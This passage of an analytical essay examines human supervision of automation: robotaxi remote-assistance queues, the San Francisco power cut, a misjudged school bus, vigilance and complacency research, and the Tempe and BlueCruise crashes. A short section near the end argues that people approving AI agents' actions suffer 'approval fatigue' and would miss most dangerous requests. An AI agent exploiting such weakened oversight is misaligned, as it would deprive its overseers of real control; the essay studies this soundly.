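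One person cannot continuously watch a large fleet. If a person looks at each of 43 cars for 2 seconds, a full round takes 86 seconds, and in that time a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 860 metres. The person's attention would also lapse, as the next section explains. A company with that many cars per person therefore has little choice but to let the cars signal when they need help.

### Workload

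Wang and Pinto found no commonly accepted formal definition of workload, but most researchers relate the mental resources a task requires to those the person has available. Early theories assumed a single pool of attention. Multiple resource theory, which now prevails, assumes separate pools for seeing and hearing, for perceiving, thinking and acting, and for spatial and verbal material. Performance drops when any one pool is overloaded.

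By this theory, a remote assistant could study a camera view while listening to a passenger more easily than study two camera views at once. They might still have trouble making two decisions at once. Harold Pashler's bottleneck theory, also in the survey, holds that a person can't begin choosing a second response until they have finished choosing the first.

Researchers measure workload through task performance, people's own ratings, or bodily signals, and these measures often give different results. Performance is hard to interpret because it can suffer when people have too little to do as well as too much. A remote assistance centre that staffs for emergencies will have quiet hours, so its operators may experience both in one shift.

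Before hiring anyone, analysts can simulate many shifts with a discrete-event simulation to estimate how long machines will wait and how busy each operator will be. The program draws a random time for each machine's next request, queues the request, passes it to the next free operator and draws a random time for the operator to answer it. The answer times are the weak point because people speed up, slow down and make mistakes under pressure. A simulation that draws every answer time from the same distribution won't capture these effects when the queue is long.

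### What remote assistants do at Waymo, Tesla and WeRide

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Software passes each car's question to a free assistant with the right certification, who then returns to a common pool, so no assistant has a fixed set of cars. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. The 70 also include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, whose cases presumably last much longer than a routine question.

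Waymo adds in its letter that the car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. One tool comes closer to remote driving, because it could let an agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo reported that nobody had used it outside training.

According to Tesla's letter, its assistants may also, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Link delay then affects their steering as it would any remote driver's, and their mistakes directly affect how the car moves. Remote driving also changes the queue, because an operator who is driving one car cannot put it aside to answer another.

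The Chinese company WeRide has a ratio close to Waymo's 43 vehicles per operator. According to Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine citing a newsletter's account of an earnings call, WeRide reported 40 vehicles per operator for 2025, up from 10 a year before. In Saudi Arabia the figure was three. The newsletter Changing Lanes claims that WeRide's operators can drive the vehicles remotely. If so, their job is different from that of Waymo's operators.

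### A queue for 3,000 robotaxis

Because Waymo's agents work as a pool, a queue describes them better than fan-out does. Waymo keeps its request rate confidential, so the inputs here are assumptions. Let all 3,000 cars be on the road, let each send one request an hour, and let each request take an agent 60 seconds. The work arriving is

3,000 × 1 × 60/3,600 = 50 agents' worth

With 70 agents on duty, each is busy 71% of the time. The chance that all 70 are busy at once is about one in 200, according to a formula telephone engineers have used since the early twentieth century. A large pool can therefore keep its agents busy while rarely making machines wait. A single supervisor who was busy 71% of the time would often keep machines waiting.

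Suppose demand triples to 9,000 requests an hour, enough work for 150 agents. The agents answer 4,200 an hour, so the queue grows by 80 requests a minute, without limit.

A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new questions. If every car stood still until somebody replied, the fleet would settle with about 1,400 cars moving and 1,600 stopped, and each request would wait about 22 minutes, which is hardly better. The queue would be much shorter if cars could resolve their own questions while they waited, and Waymo claims in its letter that the vast majority of requests end this way.

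On these assumptions, 70 agents can handle 1.4 requests per car per hour, so a rise of just over 40%, far less than a tripling, would overload them. If agents under pressure took 80 seconds per answer instead of 60, they could complete only 3,150 requests an hour, barely more than arrive on a normal day.

The assumed 60 seconds may be too long for most requests, since Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If each request took 10 seconds, ordinary demand would occupy about eight agents, and demand would have to rise more than eightfold before the queue grew without limit.

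The one-in-200 figure also depends on cars getting into difficulty independently. The pool can handle a street closure, which affects a few cars, but a power cut affects hundreds in the same way at the same time.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests spiked, a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained that the company had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them to match its current scale.

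Waymo (2026) gave the details in a filing to the state regulator. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

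The figure of 1,593 counts stops, but several accounts misreport it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. According to the filing, congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops, so nobody outside Waymo can tell how many cars were waiting for an agent.

In the assumed queue, if the 2,171 cars outside San Francisco in a fleet of 3,000 each kept sending one request an hour, 70 agents would have time left for about 2,030 requests an hour from the city. The 829 cars there would fill that time if each sent one request every 25 minutes, which a car crossing a blacked-out district could easily do. This is only an illustration, since the real request rate and the number of agents on duty that evening are unknown.

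*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. City records list 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency admits that it cannot use its records to fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

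The hotline was a second queue, and it failed during the same surge. According to the county transport authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo cited the large number of remote assistance requests as one reason for slow answers in both queues. A model with only cars and agents would leave out the dispatchers, who needed an answer most urgently. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a California law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

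Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. The timeline partly supports him. The surge in requests came five hours after the first dark signals, and Waymo took another 55 minutes to suspend the service. In Sheridan's terms, the agents were intervening, but nobody was monitoring the fleet closely enough to act on the trend. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. But the cars sent these requests because their software was designed to do so, and Waymo has changed that as well. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and should reduce the number of requests.

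Reducing the number of questions is probably the better remedy, because a company would otherwise need a large reserve of trained people to cover a rare surge, and they would have little to do on other days. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter that staff track in real time how busy the assistants are, and can add assistants, move work to another centre or reduce demand by making fewer robotaxis available.

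Stopped cars can also create more work for the agents. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the power cut. To clear such a jam, staff may have to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The simple queue has the same flaw, because it takes requests in order of arrival regardless of which car is blocking the rest.

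### A wrong answer about a school bus

An answer can also be timely but wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account of such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) but has not yet determined the cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the arms were still out, and the car behind followed, but there was no crash.

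The car had acted correctly before it sent its request. The exchange would still count as a success in a queueing model, because an agent was free, answered, and got the car moving again.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) discusses the case and asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow link led the agent to see outdated pictures. Neither a missing licence nor a slow link seems a likely explanation. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The company gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the bus displayed its signals throughout the exchange. The report also questions the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice, and this doubt is better founded. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors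 and reject one that would cause a collision, but it is much less able to check the answer to a question that it sent because its software was uncertain.

Signal detection theory, which Wang and Pinto describe as one of the most successful quantitative theories of human performance, helps to separate two possible causes of an agent's error. Sensitivity is how well the agent can tell active signals from inactive ones. Response bias is how readily they answer "yes" when in doubt. A sharper picture or more time would improve sensitivity. Training could shift the bias towards "yes", though some cars would then wait behind buses that are merely parked. Those waits are worth accepting when missing an active signal may endanger a child, but a company that judges its agents mainly on speed could push them towards "no". Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, but has not published either.

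### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose three fleets each have 3,000 cars. All the figures are invented.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars per agent | 43 | 43 | 10 |
| Requests per car per hour | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Time per request | 30 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Share of time agents are busy | 7% | 93% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Wrong answers per hour, whole fleet | 0.6 | 39 | 30 |

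Fleets A and B have the same number of agents per car, but a minor disruption would make B's queue grow out of control, and B produces 65 times as many wrong answers as A. Fleet C has over four times as many agents per car as A and would cope with a surge better than B, yet it produces 50 times as many wrong answers as A. These rows don't measure how much harm a wrong answer does, so a mistake about a dirty seat counts the same as one about a school bus.

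Investors can read a rising ratio of vehicles to operators as a sign of lower costs, because the company employs fewer staff per car. The ratio may rise because the cars need less help or because the company has accepted longer waits. WeRide's move from 10 vehicles per operator to 40 could reflect either.

Waymo's public figures set only a loose upper limit on how often agents answer requests from its cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars drive about 4 million miles in that time. If each request took 60 seconds of an agent's time, the agents could answer at most one request every 5.7 miles, or about one a mile if each took 10 seconds. The true rate could be anywhere below those limits.

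All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their assistants help. Cummings, now at George Mason University, suggests a motive in remarks that Futurism reprints from *Wired*, arguing that the frequency would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are". Waymo calls the raw number of requests immaterial, because most resolve themselves before an agent replies, and says that the detailed figures would help its competitors. It has a point about the raw number, since a request that the car resolves without help is not a sign of dependence. But the company could publish how many requests did need a person, and unanswered requests helped fill the queue in San Francisco.

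Partial disclosure can be hard to interpret. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6% now. Its cars have presumably got better at driving round such obstacles, but without the totals, the percentages would also fit a fleet whose cars request more help than before in other situations.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked the American road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance. His own report looks closely at link delays, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds. These delays matter for remote driving, but for remote advice the wait for a free agent can be hundreds of times longer. The regulator would therefore learn more from the response times in each company's worst hour, broken down by type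 of request, and from the share of answers that later proved wrong.

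## Why do people who only monitor often fail to step in?

Waymo's remote assistants respond when a car sends them a question, but the safety driver in a test vehicle has to notice problems without being prompted. This job is harder than it sounds, and people were doing similar ones badly long before there were automated cars. Psychologists have several explanations, which should be kept separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

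### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over when conditions become abnormal. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, including the abnormal conditions.
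2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an unpractised one makes it swing to either side of the target. An expert who has spent months watching may have become unpractised again, and takes over just when the process needs more skill than usual.
3. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People acquire this by controlling the process and seeing the results, and they forget it if they rarely use it.
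4. The operator must know what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to act at once cannot.
5. Before any of that, the operator must notice the problem, which means watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge held that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour.

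An automatic alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly if it makes decisions faster than the person and takes more into account.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Running the process manually would also have given the operators some practice.

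The paper reports no experiment of its own, but its premises can be tested separately, and some have held up better than others.

### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in one-second steps. About twelve times each half-hour, the pointer made a double step, which they had to respond to. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

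People detect fewer signals as they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. It sets in early and then levels off, and Mackworth's watchers were catching more than 70% of the signals at the end. Bainbridge's statement that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" is therefore stronger than Mackworth's results support. But his signals were far more frequent than dangerous failures of a good automated system, and people are worse at detecting rare signals even when they aren't tired.

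Signal detection theory, which separated two kinds of error in the school bus case, shows why. At each check, a watcher has some evidence that something is wrong, and this evidence varies even when all is well. The watcher acts if it exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence during a failure and the average during normal running, measured in standard deviations. If *p* is the share of checks on which there really is a failure, and a miss costs as much as a false alarm, the threshold that minimises errors is

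threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

The second term grows as failures become rarer. The next table applies the formula to a watcher with a sensitivity of 3, which is quite good.

| Share of checks with a real failure | Best threshold | Failures caught | False alarms per 10,000 normal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 93% | 668 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 49% | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.8 | 21% | 0.7 |
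| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 6% | 0.02 |

This watcher sees equally well in every row. The detection rate falls sharply because someone who expects almost everything to be normal needs stronger evidence before acting.

Missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking for nothing. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the third row falls back to 1.5. The watcher then catches 93% of failures again, but intervenes unnecessarily about 70 times for each real failure caught. A company that criticises safety drivers for braking too often therefore pushes their threshold up.

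Fatigue can also reduce sensitivity. If d′ drops from 3 to 2 while the threshold stays at 3.0, the share of failures caught falls from 49% to 15%. Psychologists still disagree about how much each change contributes to the decrement. In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity was an artefact of how researchers calculated it, and that people mostly become less willing to respond. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani found evidence for a shift in threshold, a loss of sensitivity and lapses of attention. The distinction matters in practice because a rest break may restore sensitivity but won't make failures more common.

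### Trusting a machine that usually works

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it depends on how reliable the machine has been and on the person's other tasks, and it can begin in the first minutes of a shift.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the standard experiment in 1993. In a simplified flight simulation, 24 people steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the automation missed a fault, the participant was supposed to step in. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two values every ten minutes for the others.

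People detected about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when its reliability varied. Averaged over the groups, the automation was equally reliable in both conditions, so the number of failures does not explain the gap. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected nearly all the failures. In this experiment, complacency therefore seemed to be more a decision about where to direct limited attention than a sign of laziness.

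Checking a reliable system only occasionally can be reasonable. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, two specialists in how people monitor machines, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor would look only occasionally at something that seldom fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often people look with how often they should. How often a driver should look is difficult to judge, because the driver's own experience is a poor guide to the car's failure rate. For example, a system that fails dangerously on an average of one trip in 25 still has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing a test route 73 times in a row without a dangerous failure.

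### Losing track of the situation

People can also look in the right place but fail to understand what they see. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, at levels of automation from fully manual to fully automated. When the system failed and people had to decide alone, those who had worked under full automation took longer. They had perceived the relevant facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mainly to the change from actively working out decisions to passively receiving them. The loss of understanding was smaller among people who had kept some part in the decisions.

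Automation can also hide a fault from the operator. Bainbridge observed that a controller which keeps correcting for a fault may hold the readings steady until the fault is beyond control. The process then looks normal to the operator until they have to take over.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. These losses were clearest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off when they studied licensed nuclear operators in realistic plant simulators. Trained crews in a familiar control room have procedures, colleagues and displays that students in a laboratory lack, so the laboratory findings may apply better to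 a car owner with no special training than to a professional crew.

### Mistaking the mode

Mode confusion is a narrower problem, in which the person understands the outside world but is wrong about what the machine is set to do, as the pilot of Asiana Airlines flight 214 was about the autothrottle. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight. The pilots watched speed, height and direction much more than the indicators that show the automation's mode. They often failed to confirm a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Alertness alone would not have prevented these lapses, because the pilots' attention was on other information.

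Cars now have modes of this kind. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which has a hands-free mode and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches to the hands-on mode, and icons on the instrument panel show which mode is active. In hands-on mode, the car waits 15 seconds before first warning a driver whose hands are off the wheel. At 80 mph, a driver who overlooked the change could travel more than 500 metres in that time.

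### Losing skill

The evidence on skill is more mixed than Bainbridge's second premise suggests. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, gradually removing the automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up reasonably well, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out the next step. Well-learned manual skills therefore appear to last longer than cognitive ones, although Bainbridge had predicted that both would fade.

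A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* offers evidence from daily work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the video during the procedure. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

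This result is worrying, but it does not establish that the doctors had lost skill. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and once the AI was available, the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined before. The centres were also busier in the second period. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have searched less thoroughly because they had got used to a prompt, which would be closer to complacency and probably easier to reverse. A trial that withdrew the AI and measured how quickly detection recovered could help distinguish lost skill from complacency.

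### How long does it take to take over?

Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, most of them in simulators. On average, drivers first braked, steered or otherwise intervened about 2.7 seconds after the request or event, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or doing another visual task, and faster if the situation was urgent, if the alert used sound or vibration, or if they had already taken over in the same experiment. When the average time was longer, times also varied more between drivers.

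At 110 km/h, a car travels about 83 metres in 2.7 seconds. That time is much shorter than the 8 to 10 seconds that Bloomfield and colleagues cite for a comfortable takeover because it covers only the driver's first action, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding why. Slow drivers matter more to a designer than the average driver. People who know they are in a takeover experiment also have good reason to expect a takeover, so they may react faster than drivers on the road.

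In most of these studies, the car alerts the driver. A system that doesn't detect its own failure gives no alert, so the driver can start to respond only after happening to look up.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the safety driver.

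| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travelled at 44 mph | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Lidar reclassified her several times, as "other" or as a vehicle, and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
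| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looked up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
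| 0.02 | Handed over control at 39 mph | Took the wheel |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Every time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, though she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect such pedestrians, and drivers told the NTSB that they met them routinely. The company had left the safety driver to handle a known hazard that the software could not, much as in Bainbridge's first premise.

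Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the danger and the driver could take control. The software did not alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits still could not prevent the collision when the second ended, the car would only slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. In signal detection terms, Uber had raised the software's threshold and was relying on the driver to respond to the dangers it then missed.

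The Volvo's own emergency braking could have acted in the meantime, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

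#### What the safety driver was doing

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show that she had not.

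An attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, as Herzberg was stepping into the next lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This figure is cautious, because the car needed only about 21 metres to stop, which gave the driver roughly 2.7 seconds to start braking. When the safety driver looked up, she had about 19 metres left, and even instant full braking would not have stopped the car before the point of impact.

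The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The timing supports complacency over the vigilance decrement. Her longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on her first pass along the same stretch of road, so her attention did not simply wear out. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. But starting a television show was a choice, and it broke a clear company rule. The laboratory studies explain why a person in that seat tends to check less and less, but they don't show that everyone would do what she did.

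#### What the company was doing

Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. In September and October 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, who made the notes on a tablet. This let the company run more test cars. The remaining driver had to look away from the road to enter notes, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the driver used a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

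Supervisors could have caught the problem earlier by watching video from the cameras that recorded the safety driver, but they rarely did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 drivers who had broken the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because they checked so rarely, that number is a poor measure of how common the habit was. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

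The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

### Crashes in hands-free cars

Ordinary car owners have had similar lapses. After a driver died in Florida in 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, investigators found that its design permitted "overreliance on the automation" (Dobbe, 2022, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*).

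The NTSB report of March 2026 covers two later crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in BlueCruise's hands-free mode. On 24 February 2024, one hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at almost 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in a Philadelphia work zone at 72 mph, where the limit was 45, and killed their drivers. Data from both Fords showed no braking or steering by the car or the driver before impact. In both cases, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved round the obstacle moments earlier.

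Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford wanted to avoid false braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual does not specifically mention this. Emergency braking still operates at those speeds, but Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to react in such conditions. A driver who has watched the car follow traffic for months could easily conclude that it will stop for anything in its lane. Like Uber, Ford had dealt with false alarms by making the machine less responsive and relying on the person to act when it did not.

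BlueCruise uses a camera to watch the driver and warns anyone who looks away from the road for more than five seconds, but a brief glance back resets the timer. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second, spending 90% of the time looking elsewhere, without getting a warning. At the San Antonio car's speed, the driver would cover 150 metres each time they looked away. Investigators found that the San Antonio driver, who was probably using the navigation screen, repeatedly looked away before the crash and glanced only minimally at the road. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

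The San Antonio crash is the clearer example of overreliance. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking, was speeding and had probably been using her phone, and the NTSB could not separate the effects of these factors. Two crashes also cannot show whether hands-free driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because drivers of cars without automation also hit stopped vehicles, whether or not they are paying attention. Comparing the two would require crash counts and mileage from similar roads. The NTSB considers even the federal crash reports incomplete, partly because manufacturers learn of these crashes in different ways.

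### Supervisors of AI agents

The same concern now also applies to office work. AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files or writing and running code, and many ask a person to approve certain actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that such supervision weakens the abilities it depends on. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Agents also produce plans, reports and code faster than anyone can review them, and people who delegate a task get less practice at judging whether it has been done well. Some experienced programmers assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

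This position paper draws on other people's studies and users' accounts. Its case is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often supervisors miss a harmful action. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, because an agent can usually wait while a person thinks, whereas the Uber car kept moving. But approval requests resemble Mackworth's clock in that almost all of them are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the reviewer in the earlier table who treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad will let about four out of five dangerous requests through, however long the agent waits.

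## Which designs keep a person's attention on the task?

Designers have tried several ways to keep people from missing rare dangers. Some measures detect when a person's attention wanders and respond, and others change the work so that attention wanders less.

| Measure | What designers sense or change | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | The driver's gaze, head position and hands; the car warns, then stops | Drivers learn to satisfy the sensor |
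| Haptic shared control | Forces on the steering wheel, so that the driver steers along with the machine | Drivers come to rely on the force and steer worse when it disappears |
| Adaptive automation | Who does the task, depending on workload or distraction | Control can change hands at a bad moment |
| Inserted test signals | How often the person sees something worth reporting | More false alarms, and time spent on fakes |
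| Breaks, rotation and active tasks | Time on watch, and what the person does during it | Handovers, and extra tasks that turn into habits |

### Cameras, warnings and a controlled stop

A driver-monitoring system usually has a camera that estimates where the driver is looking, and sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations commission that writes international vehicle rules, sets minimum requirements for cars that steer and control their speed while a driver supervises. In the original version, a driver who looks away and never looks back triggers this sequence:

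| Latest time after looking away | What the car does | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asks the driver to look at the road | 153 m |
| 8 s | Repeats the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 244 m |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take over the steering immediately | 397 m |
| 18 s | Begins a controlled stop | 550 m |

A separate sequence applies when drivers let go of the wheel. If a driver's inattention leads to more than one controlled stop, the car must keep the feature off for the rest of the trip.

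Such a system would have gone through its whole sequence when the Uber safety driver in the Tempe crash looked away for 26.5 seconds, long before the crash. It would not have interrupted her last look down, which lasted about five seconds, because the first warning would have been due roughly when she looked up. Monitoring of this kind is therefore better at detecting a habit of looking away than at interrupting a single short glance just before a crash.

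A driver monitoring system also has to count short glances away from the road. BlueCruise's timer, for example, restarted after any brief look at the road, so short looks away did not add up. Under Regulation 171, a look back must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and manufacturers must have a strategy for repeated short looks away, but the regulation sets no limit on their number. Recent tests by Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars sold in Europe, treat a single look away of three seconds as distraction, as well as shorter looks away that add up to 10 seconds within half a minute. Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol scores driver monitoring in a new part of the rating called Safe Driving.

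In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates the safeguards on partly automated cars. To do well, a system has to monitor the driver's eyes and hands, give several kinds of alert, and slow the car if the driver doesn't respond. In March 2024 IIHS tested 14 systems and rated 11 of them poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

These ratings describe equipment, and drivers may not respond to it as the designers hoped. In another IIHS study, 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received nearly 3,900 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and over time they learned to stop the warnings from escalating. The warnings clearly changed what the drivers did with their hands, but it is less clear whether they made the drivers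 more attentive, because someone can nudge a wheel while reading a message.

There is even less evidence about crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's attention warnings. A few months later the road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because it knew of about 20 crashes in updated cars. That number isn't enough to tell whether the update helped, because nobody published how far the updated cars had driven or how often they would have crashed without it.

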